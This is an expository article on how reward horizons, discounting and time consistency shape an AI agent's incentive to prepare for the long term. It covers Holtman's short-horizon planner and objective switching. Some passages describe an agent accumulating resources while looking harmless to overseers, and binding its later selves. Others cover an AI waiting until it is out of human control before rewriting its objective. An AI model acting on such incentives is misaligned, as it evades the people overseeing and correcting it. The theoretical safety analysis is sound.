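# Finite and infinite horizons in AI objectives, and the incentive to prepare for the long term

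## Rewards, plans and horizons

An artificial agent that maximises reward needs a rule for how much of the future to count. Its objective may count reward up to a fixed date, over a moving window of a set number of future steps, or without end. The last moment whose rewards count is the agent's objective horizon. The horizon matters mainly for preparation, which means giving up reward or using resources now for the sake of later effects. Effects after the objective horizon add nothing to the total reward, so the agent has no reason to pursue them for their own sake. The theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward, and from optimal control, an older branch of mathematics that deals with how best to steer a system over time.

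A designer might want an agent to stop, or to take up a different objective, at a set time. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, consider a finite-horizon objective the appropriate model for jobs with a hard deadline. An agent also needs less practice to learn a task with a short horizon. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that in problems with a finite list of states and actions, the number of practice runs an agent needs to come within a given margin of the best policy grows, in the worst case, roughly as the cube of the number of steps. Other reasons concern control. An agent whose objective never ends may gain from gathering resources and keeping itself running to earn reward decades later, and a designer may hope that an end date removes this incentive. Or the designer may expect to know better in a year what the agent ought to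 do, and so plan to install a new reward function then, without the agent having spent the year preparing for either objective.

### States, actions and three ways to add up reward

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a number assigned by the reward function R, and the surroundings move to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history. Since the current state contains everything from the past that affects how the surroundings change next, a policy can usually ignore the rest of the history. Whether it can also ignore the time step depends on the objective.

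A textbook example in artint.info's *Decision Processes* has two states, healthy and sick, and two actions, partying and relaxing. Sam chooses one action each weekend. Partying brings a reward of 10 if Sam is healthy and 2 if sick, while relaxing brings 7 and 0. If only this weekend counts, Sam should party in either state. But a healthy Sam stays healthy with probability 0.95 after relaxing and 0.7 after partying, and a sick Sam recovers with probability 0.5 after relaxing and 0.1 after partying. Relaxing is therefore a simple form of preparation, because it gives up some reward now for a better chance of being healthy, and earning higher rewards, later.

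To compare policies the agent has to turn a stream of rewards into one number, and then maximise its expected value. There are three usual ways of doing it. Write $R_t$ for the reward at step t:

- the sum to step T: $\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t$
- the discounted infinite sum: $\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t$, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1
- the long-run average: $\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R_t$

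Without a discount or an end date, the plain sum of rewards can't distinguish a reward of 1 at every step for ever from a reward of 100 at every step for ever, because both add up to infinity. Discounting by a factor γ at each step keeps the total finite. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 the whole of the future is worth at most 100 times the largest single reward. One can read γ as an interest rate, or as the probability that the agent survives to the next step. If the objective is instead the average reward per step, any finite run of early rewards makes no difference. In an example from artint.info, receiving 1,000,000 and then 1 for ever has the same average as receiving 0 and then 1 for ever. An agent maximising the average would therefore accept any finite loss of reward while preparing, provided that the preparation raises the reward it ends up with.

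The choice among the three is no technicality. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent chooses once, at the start, among three routes. One pays nothing for two steps and then 2 at every step; another pays nothing for five steps and then 10; the last pays nothing for six steps and then 11. Over five steps the routes yield 6, 0 and 0, so the +2 route wins. With γ = 0.9 and no end they yield 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, and the +10 route wins narrowly. The long-run average favours the +11 route. The length of a finite horizon matters just as much. The +10 route is best for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and from 17 steps on the +11 route overtakes it. (Kaelbling and colleagues name the +10 route as the best at 1,000 steps, but that looks like a slip: the sums are 9,950 for it and 10,934 for the +11 route.)

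### Working backwards from the end

Backward induction finds the best policy under a fixed end date by solving the last step first, then using each answer to solve the step before it. Suppose Sam has three weekends left and doesn't discount the later ones.

Nothing follows the last weekend, so Sam parties in either state, for a reward of 10 if healthy and 2 if sick. These are the values of arriving at the last weekend healthy or sick, and they are all Sam needs to solve the weekend before. If Sam is sick with two weekends left, a party is worth 2 now plus 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 later, or 4.8. Relaxing is worth 0 now plus 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 later, or 6, so Sam should relax. Repeating the calculation one weekend further back fills in the table.

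| Weekends left | Healthy: relax | Healthy: party | Sick: relax | Sick: party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | **10** | 0 | **2** |
| 2 | 16.6 | **17.6** | **6** | 4.8 |
| 3 | 24.02 | **24.12** | **11.8** | 9.16 |

When Sam is sick, the best action on the last weekend differs from the best action on earlier ones, although neither his tastes nor the odds have changed. When he is healthy, partying is better until there are four weekends left to plan for. Relaxing is then worth 30.50 and partying 30.42, so relaxing to stay well becomes slightly better. An agent with a fixed end date must therefore take into account how much time is left, because its state alone does not determine the best action.

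With a discounted infinite objective, an agent doesn't need to track time to act optimally. Infinitely many weekends always remain, with the same odds and the same relative weights, so the best action in a given state never changes. At γ = 0.8, the rule for Sam is to party when healthy and relax when sick. An agent with a long-run average objective can also follow a single rule, but here that rule is to always relax, which earns about 6.36 a weekend, compared with 6.25 for the discounted agent's policy.

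The finite-horizon and infinite-horizon cases have different versions of the Bellman equation, the recursion that defines the value V of a state under the best policy. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and k is the number of steps left.

| | Fixed end date | Discounted, no end |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | $V_k(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')\right]$ | $V(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]$ |
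| Where it starts | $V_0(s)=0$: nothing counts after the end | Nowhere: the same V stands on both sides |
| Best action depends on | State and steps left | State alone |

On the left, there is a separate value function for each number of steps remaining, and backward induction computes them one after another. On the right, there is one value function, and the usual method is to guess it, put the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the result until the values settle. For Sam, they settle at 35.71 when healthy and 23.81 when sick.

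All this assumes that rewards and probabilities do not change with the date. *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks* (2019) gives a more general form of the finite-end equation, which counts steps forwards and lets the reward depend on the step number. An objective that changes partway needs that form. Once the reward depends on the date, the agent needs a clock again, whether or not rewards are discounted.

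### Agents with and without a clock

Control theorists had long known that an agent with a finite horizon needs to know how much time remains, and Harada made the point for reinforcement learning in 1997. But Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues observed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the field's research literature and popular benchmarks had largely overlooked it. Researchers routinely stopped each run after a fixed number of steps without letting the agent observe how many remained.

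Their simplest illustration has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. With three steps, jumping at the first yields 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, jumping at the second yields 0, and jumping at the last yields 1. An agent that observes the remaining time learns to wait twice and then jump. An agent that can't observe it must behave the same way in A at every step, and the best it can do is never jump. Choosing at random does not help, because if the agent jumps with probability p at each step, its expected total is p((1 − p)² − 1), which is negative for every p above zero.

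Not having a clock also distorts what an agent learns. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state by bootstrapping, which means adding the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state. At a cut-off there is no next state to add. An agent that cannot tell the last step from the others therefore gets conflicting estimates for what looks like the same state, and it averages them. Pardo and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner, a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, a penalty of 1 per move, and three steps per run. The agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. In those cases, the agent with a clock stayed put and avoided the penalty for moving.

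They then added the remaining time to the inputs of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and compared it with the ordinary version on 19 simulated control tasks. The added input improved performance on many of them. The gap was widest without discounting, where the ordinary version often diverged. With the time input, a simulated one-legged hopper that earned reward for distance learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. The resulting fall did not reduce its reward because it came after the last step that counted.

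That leap is correct if the time limit is part of the task, as in a race, but it is a fault if the designer wanted a machine that hops indefinitely and imposed the limit only to collect varied data by restarting often. For the second case, Pardo and colleagues kept the limit but had the learner still add the discounted value estimate for the state where the run stopped, because the task itself would have continued. In the grid, the agent trained this way always headed for the goal worth 50, even from cells too far away for it to get there in a three-step run. A hopper trained on runs of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps.

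An agent that isn't given the time may still take it into account. Pardo and colleagues list reasons why such agents often perform tolerably well, including that they can infer the time from other observations, such as the distance covered so far. An agent with memory may also be able to work out the time.

### Four things called a horizon

People call both the hopper's 200 steps and its million steps "horizons", and the word has two other senses. The objective horizon is part of the definition of what the agent maximises, and it does not depend on how capable the agent is.

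How far ahead a planner searches is a fact about its computation, and it can differ from how far ahead its objective extends. *Planning Horizon*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the term for how far ahead an agent looks when it decides. Its examples range from a doctor who plans two stages, a test and then a treatment, to the module that keeps a legged robot upright, which has to plan to go on forever. If Sam has the endless objective with γ = 0.8 but looks only one weekend ahead, Sam will party when sick, which is a mistake by Sam's own standard. Looking two weekends ahead is enough to correct it. A short search makes an agent worse at pursuing a distant objective without shortening the objective's horizon.

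An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up reward before starting again. It may be as long as the objective horizon the designer has in mind, as in the race, or much shorter, as with the hopper. Which objective a system learns from its episodes is a separate, empirical question.

The remaining sense of "horizon", the one in the news, is the length of task that an AI system can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to a model's success rate against those times, and reads off the duration at which the model should succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model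 capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. A time horizon of this kind measures difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The figure also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the curve and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

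These figures don't show which rewards a model's objective includes. A model that can finish a day-long task might have an objective that ends with the current conversation. The module that keeps the robot upright would fail all of METR's tasks, even though its objective has no end.

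## Fixed end dates, moving windows and discounting

A fixed end date, a moving window and a discount factor are all ways to weight future rewards. They differ in how the weights change as time passes, which determines whether the agent will carry out its plans.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow an agent to use a different set of weights at each age. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent, deciding at step k, gives to a reward at step t. At step k it maximises the expected value of

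$$V_k=\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d^k_t\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t. The weights together form what Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix, with one column for each age.

| Objective | Weight at age k on reward at step t | What the weight depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date T | 1 if t ≤ T, otherwise 0 | the date |
| Moving window of H steps | 1 if t < k + H, otherwise 0 | the delay |
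| Geometric discounting | $\gamma^{t-k}$ | the delay |
| Hyperbolic discounting | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, with κ > 0 | the delay |
| Power discounting | $t^{-\beta}$, with β > 1 | the date |

The economist Robert Strotz introduced the distinction in the last column. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) uses the example of a glass of champagne next 26 September. If a person cares about it because that day is a birthday, its weight stays the same as the day approaches, but if its weight depends on how far off the day is, it changes as time passes.

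### When an agent keeps to its plans

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time consistent if, in every possible environment, the agent at a later age still ranks the same policies best. Their theorem gives an exact test. The weights are time consistent if and only if, for every age k, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

Ageing may scale all the remaining weights up or down together, but it must not change the ratio between any two of them.

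In one half of the proof, the weights at age k are $\alpha_k$ times the original ones, so the value of every plan from step k onwards is multiplied by the same positive number and the ranking of plans doesn't change. The proof of the other half in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) constructs an environment in which a change in the ratio of two weights reverses the agent's preference. Suppose the weight of step t₂ relative to an earlier step t₁ is greater at age k than at age 1. The agent must choose between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂, where r is halfway between the old ratio and the new one. At age 1 the agent prefers the earlier reward, and at age k it prefers the later one.

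A window of two steps fails the test at once. At step 1 the agent gives step 2 a weight of 1 and step 3 a weight of 0. At step 2 it gives both a weight of 1. Offered ½ at step 2 or 1 at step 3, it plans at step 1 to take the ½, and at step 2 it holds out for the 1. A fixed end date passes, because the weights on the remaining steps never change. (After the end date every weight is zero and all actions tie, which causes trouble of its own.)

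Strotz's earlier result follows from the theorem. Suppose that the weight depends only on the delay, so that $d^k_t=w(t-k)$ for some function w. Lattimore and Hutter call such a scheme sliding. Comparing age 2 with age 1, consistency requires $w(t-2)=\alpha_2\,w(t-1)$ for every t from 2 onwards. Each further step of delay therefore divides the weight by the same number, and with $\gamma=1/\alpha_2$,

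$$w(n)=w(0)\,\gamma^n.$$

So geometric discounting is the only consistent sliding scheme. Strotz, who worked in continuous time, illustrated this with calendar years. Under geometric discounting, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so an earlier decision about how to divide consumption between the two years still holds.

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) restates the result by splitting geometric discounting into two independent properties: time homogeneity and multiplicativity. Time homogeneity means that the weight depends only on the delay. Multiplicativity means that the weight over a long delay is the product of the weights over the shorter delays that make it up. A fixed end date has only multiplicativity, and a moving window has only time homogeneity. In a two-step window, for example, a delay of one step has weight 1, but a delay of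 two steps has weight 0 instead of 1 × 1.

A designer who wants consistent plans can therefore attach any weights to dates, provided that the agent knows the date and uses the same weights at every age. But the best action may then depend on the date, as it did for Sam with a few weekends left. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a learning method that accounted for this dependence earned more reward and learned faster than an earlier method for non-geometric discounting that ignored it.

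### When to leave the path

Lattimore and Hutter use the example of a path to show what an agent can lose through inconsistency. At each step the agent can walk on for no reward or leave. Leaving at step t gives a single reward of t/(t + 1), which rises towards 1 as t increases but never reaches it.

| Leave at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
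| Value seen from step 1 with γ = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.600 | **0.608** | 0.583 | 0.547 | 0.506 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent plans to leave at step 3. When it gets there, leaving is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it leaves as planned. An agent whose end date falls after step 5 walks until step 5 and collects 5/6.

An agent with a window of two steps starts by planning to leave at step 2, which earns 2/3, rather than at step 1, which earns 1/2. At step 2 its window includes step 3, where leaving earns 3/4, so it continues. The same thing happens at every step, and the agent never earns anything. Strotz describes a similar pattern in a footnote about a miser who saves for a planned purchase and keeps postponing it.

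Lengthening the window doesn't help. With a window of a thousand steps, the agent always plans to leave 999 steps from now, so it never leaves. An agent with a one-step window takes the 1/2 immediately, so on this path it does better than every agent with a longer window.

The problem arises because the window gives full weight to its last step. Suppose that the agent looks only two steps ahead but discounts the second by γ = 0.9. At step 2, leaving is worth 0.667 and waiting 0.675, so it waits. At step 3, leaving is worth 0.75 and waiting 0.72, so it leaves, as the agent with unlimited foresight does. Lattimore and Hutter prove a general version of this result in terms of regret, the value that the agent at step 1 loses, by its own weights, because it later changes its mind. Regret is at most the sum of the differences between the weights at successive ages. If a designer cuts off geometric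 discounting at a depth of N steps, that sum is roughly the total weight of steps N to 2N. For γ = 0.9 and N = 50, this is less than 0.06 when each reward lies between 0 and 1. In an undiscounted window, each new step enters at full weight, so the bound grows to about the length of the window and guarantees nothing.

The path is an unusually harsh environment. Programs for games such as chess often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games reward players for always waiting one more move.

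### Lazy immortals and effective horizons

Removing the end date without adding a discount also makes an agent wait for ever, even though it has no moving window. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives nothing until it first chooses a certain action. If it does so at step k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. An agent with a lifetime of m steps should wait until step m, so with a lifetime of a million steps it collects 0.999999. As the lifetime grows, the best time to collect goes to infinity, and the limiting policy is to wait for ever and collect nothing. Such an agent has no best plan, rather than a plan it later breaks, because any plan to collect at step k is worse than the plan to collect at step k + 1.

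*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, gives a version in which the waiting consists of work. After √l consecutive days of work, the agent can take l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with 930 days to live should work for the first 30 and rest for the other 900. Alternating two days of work with four of rest would give it only 620 days of holiday. In the limit of an endless life, the agent never stops working, and its total reward is zero. The paper summarizes the problem as "Immortal agents are lazy", although this agent spends its whole life preparing.

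Discounting prevents the laziness when rewards are bounded, but it introduces its own time scale. Hutter measures this scale by the effective horizon, which is the number of further steps after which at most half of the agent's remaining weight is left. In the table, the agent uses the same list of weights at every age.

| Weight on step k | Effective horizon at age k | As the agent ages |
|---|---|---|
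| 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | shrinks |
| $\gamma^k$ | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | stays the same |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | equals the agent's age |
| $k^{-1-\varepsilon}$, with ε > 0 | about $(2^{1/\varepsilon}-1)\,k$ | grows in proportion to age |
| $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | about k² | grows faster than age |

An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of 7 steps, and one with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 69, although the objective horizon of both is infinite. These effective horizons cover at least half of the total discount weight, but the choice of one half is arbitrary. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a horizon that covers all but a fraction ε of the weight. With ε = 0.01, this horizon is 459 steps for the agent with γ = 0.99.

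A short effective horizon limits preparation less strictly than an end date does. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003, but a reward of a million is still worth 27 now. An end date before then gives it no weight, whatever its size. When rewards are bounded, however, geometric discounting can lead to too little preparation. Exploring an unfamiliar environment is a kind of preparation because the knowledge is useful later, and Lattimore and Hutter point out that a geometric discounter has no incentive to explore beyond a certain amount. It may settle permanently on an inferior option. The schemes in the lower rows of the table avoid a fixed time scale while remaining consistent. Hutter finds some appeal in a horizon that grows with age, because people aged k seldom plan for more than the next k years.

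Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated several of these schemes on the web-based platform described in *AIXIjs* (2017). At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step route with 1,000 at the end. Over 200 steps, the geometric agents always followed their plans, earning 792 with γ at 0.4 or less and 33,000 with γ at 0.6 or more. An agent with power discounting took the small reward for about 100 steps, then gradually moved to the long route without breaking a plan. One hyperbolic agent, with κ = 1.8, never set out on the long route because at every step it planned to take the 4 once more before starting.

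The theory predicts these patterns, but the parameter values are puzzling. Under the stated formula, an agent with κ = 1.8 assigns a value of about 100 to setting out immediately and about 89 to setting out one step later, so it shouldn't have delayed. The simulation is better read as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

### An agent that foresees its own changes of mind

The agent that walks the path for ever is naive, meaning that it expects its later selves to follow its current plan. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call such inconsistency an artifact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions, and they give their agents a fixed lifetime to avoid it. But an agent with a moving window might predict its later actions correctly. Strotz identified two strategies for such an agent.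 It can precommit, by restricting its later choices or attaching a penalty to them, or it can look for the best plan among those it will actually carry out.

Take the two-step window on the path again. If the agent at step 1 expects to walk on at step 2, its best option is to leave now for 1/2. If it could buy a device that forced it to leave at step 2, it would collect 2/3, so it should pay anything up to 1/6 for the device. An agent with an end date after step 5 would pay nothing, because at every step until then it still wants to leave at step 5. (It might have reasons to stop other people from changing its objective, but that is a separate matter.)

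The conflict between an agent's present and later selves can also affect what happens beyond the window. With a ten-step window, the agent at step 1 counts rewards only up to step 10, but at step 8 it will count rewards up to step 17. It may then give up reward at steps 8, 9 and 10 to build something that yields reward from step 11 onwards. The agent at step 1 counts only the loss, so it has a reason to make the project impossible, for instance by locking away the materials. The lock may still hold at step 50, so an agent with no interest in step 50 can take actions that determine what happens then. This incentive for long-term preparation arises because the window moves, and a fixed end date doesn't create it.

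*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers how a capable AI might handle preferences that change over time. Its example uses hyperbolic weights with κ = 1. On Monday, a reward of 16 on Tuesday is worth 8 and a reward of 30 on Wednesday is worth 10, so the agent wants to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth only 15, so the agent takes the 16. An agent that could edit its own objective might prevent such reversals by permanently assigning its current weights to specific dates. The same edit would give an agent with a moving window a fixed end date. A designer who wanted a permanently short-sighted assistant would then have an agent to which nothing matters once H steps have passed since the edit.

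Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent might also bind its later self by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information. They add that it might not rewrite its objective, either because its makers have blocked such edits or because it prefers to wait until it is out of human control. Strotz gave a more ordinary reason for not binding oneself when the future is uncertain, since doing so may give up an option that turns out to be valuable.

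### A game between successive selves

An agent that has no way to bind its later selves can treat each of them as a separate player in a game. In Lattimore and Hutter's three-step example, the agent at step 1 gives the steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 now, worth 8, which ends the game. Or it can take 1 now and choose at step 2 between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 at step 3. By the step-1 weights, taking 1 and then 3 is worth 5 in total, and taking 1, 1 and then 3 is worth 9.

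At step 2, however, the weights on steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1, so taking the 3 is worth 9 and taking 1 followed by 3 is worth only 6. A naive agent continues, expecting 9, and ends up with 5. An agent that reasons backwards from its later choice takes the 4 immediately. It would also give up as much as 1 unit of value to bind its choice at step 2, since that would raise its total from 8 to 9.

The solution concept is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no single self, after any history, could do better by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists under their assumptions, which include bounded rewards and finitely many actions. They cut the game off at a finite step, solve it by backward induction, repeat this with later and later cut-offs, and show that some sequence of the resulting policies converges to an equilibrium of the infinite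 game.

The existence of an equilibrium doesn't determine what the agent will do, because there can be more than one. With a two-step window, the path has exactly two equilibria, leaving at any odd step and leaving at any even step. Under the odd rule, the agent at step 1 knows that if it walks on, it will also walk on at step 2, and that step 3 lies outside its window. So it leaves and gets 1/2. Under the even rule, it waits one step and gets 2/3. The first self would do best to adopt the even rule, but this works only if the later selves follow it too. Similarly, with a window of H steps, leaving at every Hth step is an equilibrium that gives the agent H/(H + 1). Foresight thus stops the agent from walking forever, but makes its behaviour depend on which equilibrium its successive selves settle on.

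Economists have met the same difficulty. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports that Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria when they added a form of non-geometric discounting to a standard model of economic growth. Researchers in reinforcement learning have nevertheless begun to train agents to find an equilibrium of this kind. One example is *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026), which describes progress in continuous time as very limited so far. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique answer as another reason to choose time-consistent weights.

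### Holtman's short-horizon planner

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman (2021) proposes a moving window as a safety feature. The agent acts for an unlimited time but plans only N steps ahead. At every step it builds a model, called the planning world, that starts from the current situation and stops after N steps. It computes the best policy for that world, takes that policy's first action in the real world, and starts again. Holtman argues that the agent will never start a long-term plan to invest in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps. This should make it easier for overseers to interpret the agent's actions and foresee bad outcomes.

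The design avoids the incentive to precommit because, in the planning world, the agent follows one policy to the end and no later self has a different window. Holtman also states that none of the paper's designs uses a learned model of the agent's own behaviour to construct the planning world. The agent therefore does not predict that it will change its mind and has no reason to guard against doing so.

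Holtman's claim is also right about any single investment. If a project costs something now and brings nothing within N steps, it lowers the total in the planning world, and the agent rejects it. (If the project costs nothing, the agent is indifferent, and the way it breaks ties decides.)

But Holtman's planner is the naive moving-window agent, so it can end up making a long-term investment through a series of short-term plans. Suppose that at each step it can either cash in a stock of resources, which ends the task, or double the stock. With N = 2 and no discount, cashing in a stock of 100 now yields 100, while doubling it and cashing in at the next step yields 200, so the agent doubles it. At the next step the agent faces the same choice with larger numbers and doubles the stock again. After 30 steps the stock is about a billion times its original size, and the agent has still not cashed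 in.

Every step in this sequence follows Holtman's rule, because the agent expected to benefit from each doubling one step later. Yet it has accumulated resources for fifteen times as long as its planning horizon. An overseer who inspected its plan at each step would be reassured that it intended to collect its reward at the next one, and would be wrong every time. The narrower claim about individual plans still holds in such environments, but the benefit for oversight that Holtman expects does not.

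Discounting inside the window would stop the accumulation only if γ were below 1/2, because doubling the stock would then no longer make up for the delay. An agent with an end date at step 10 would double the stock nine times and then cash in.

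## A reward that counts only until a date

A fixed end date lets an agent keep to its plans, but those plans differ from the plans of an agent whose objective has no end. This matters to a designer who intends to change an agent's objective at a set time t. The designer may want a transition agent, which pursues a reward function R until t, including all the long-term projects R calls for, and then switches to a second reward function R′ without having prepared for it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes such an agent as a pure maximiser of one objective before the transition and of the other after it, with nothing to gain from blocking or encouraging the change.

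A designer may have reason to want an agent to invest in projects that its later self will not value, because the projects are still useful if the designer's review at t leaves R almost unchanged or if someone else takes over the old task. Similarly, a manager on a one-year contract does the job badly if they skip all maintenance because the breakdowns will come in the second year.

### Two faults in one formula

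An indicator is a quantity that equals 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it does not. Write $I_{\le t}$ for the indicator of "the time is at most t". The obvious way to combine the two objectives is

$$R^*=I_{\le t}R+(1-I_{\le t})R'.$$

The switched reward counts R up to time t and R′ afterwards, and the agent knows this from the start. Without the R′ term, it becomes the truncated reward $I_{\le t}R$, and nothing after t counts. In a February 2018 version of *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call the switched reward tempting and explain why an agent that maximises it is not a transition agent.

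Let A be the total of R up to time t, B the total of R after t, and B′ the total of R′ after t.

| Objective | What the agent maximises before t |
|---|---|
| Long-term R | A + B |
| Truncated R | A |
| Switched reward | A + B′ |

After t the agent can no longer change A, so with the switched reward it maximises B′, as the designer intended. Before t it should maximise A + B, but the formula has B′ in place of B. The agent therefore pursues R only up to t, and it will give up some of A to prepare for R′.

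For example, a workshop robot might get a reward of 1 from R for each paperclip and 1 from R′ for each unit of cleaning. Before the switch, it has time for one job. It can make a single paperclip by hand, build a machine that will make 3 paperclips after the switch, or build a machine that will do 5 units of cleaning after the switch. Both machines run by themselves once built.

| Objective | One paperclip now | Paperclip machine | Cleaning machine |
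|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term R | 1 | **3** | 0 |
| Truncated R | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Switched reward | 1 | 0 | **5** |

A transition agent builds the paperclip machine. With the truncated reward, the robot makes one paperclip, and with the switched reward, it spends the time meant for making paperclips preparing to clean.

Rescaling the rewards fixes only half of the problem. If R′ gives 0.1 per unit of cleaning, the cleaning machine is worth 0.5 and the robot makes the paperclip instead. But rescaling can't get it to build the paperclip machine, because paperclips made after t have zero weight at any scale. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a corrective reward at the moment of the switch, which restores B and cancels B′.

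The switched reward suits some purposes. If the owner of the workshop wants paperclips until t and clean floors afterwards, and values them at these rates, the cleaning machine is the best choice. But the formula is wrong for a designer who wants the robot to work for R as though no change were coming.

### What a truncated agent does about later effects

As with any fixed end date, effects after t never matter to a truncated agent for their own sake. If two policies give the same probabilities to everything that happens up to t, they have the same value, whatever they lead to later. The robot would not give up a hundredth of a paperclip for a machine that makes a million of them next week. Nor would it give up a hundredth of a paperclip to stop the workshop burning down the day after t. The fate of the workshop may therefore depend on how the software breaks ties. (The agent may still act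 on the later period if that earns reward before t, for instance by trading a later service for help now or by building a successor.)

This indifference ends if the objective also counts anything after t. Suppose the designer gives paperclips made after t a weight of 0.01. The machine that produces 3 of them is then worth 0.03, so the robot still makes its single paperclip, which is worth 1. But a machine that produces 101 is worth 1.01, so the robot builds it. Even a small bonus if the workshop is tidy the day after t would give the robot a reason to plan past t, and would break ties between plans that earn the same reward up to t.

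An end date also changes how an agent treats risk before the date arrives. Pardo and colleagues built a small problem in which a car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns a reward of 1 for getting there. At each step the car can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one place with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves it forward one place with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. With unlimited time and no discounting, the car should stay in the queue, because it will certainly arrive. If the car is one place from the exit with two steps left, queueing first gives it a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 chance of arriving in time, and overtaking first gives it 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. With one step left, the chance is 0.5 if it queues and 0.8 if it overtakes, so it should overtake. Pardo and colleagues' learning agent, which could observe the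 remaining time, learned to adjust when it overtook to the time and distance left. If a designer wanted the car to reach the exit eventually, and set the date for some other reason, the overtaking would add a needless risk of collision.

Reinforcement-learning software often uses "truncation" in nearly the opposite sense. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, which documents a widely used library of training environments, uses it to mean an outside cut-off after which the learner still estimates the reward that would have followed. That estimate supplies the missing B. The same method kept Pardo and colleagues' hopper going for a million steps.

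### Weighting a reward and replacing an objective

Instead of weighting two rewards from the start, a designer could give the agent R with no end date and replace it with R′ at t. Both designs apply the same reward function at each step, but in this one the agent would be maximising R with no end date until the switch.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the difference precise. Write $S_i$ for the state at step i, $\Theta_i$ for the reward function in force at that step, and m for the last step. An agent deciding at step k might maximise either

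$$\sum_{i=k+1}^{m}R(S_i;\Theta_i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{i=k+1}^{m}R(S_i;\Theta_k).$$

The left-hand sum scores each future step with the reward function that will be in force at that step, while the right-hand sum scores every future step with the one in force now. If the function in force is R until t and R′ afterwards, the left-hand sum is the switched reward. Until t, an agent that uses the right-hand sum judges its whole future by R, and after t it judges its whole future by R′.

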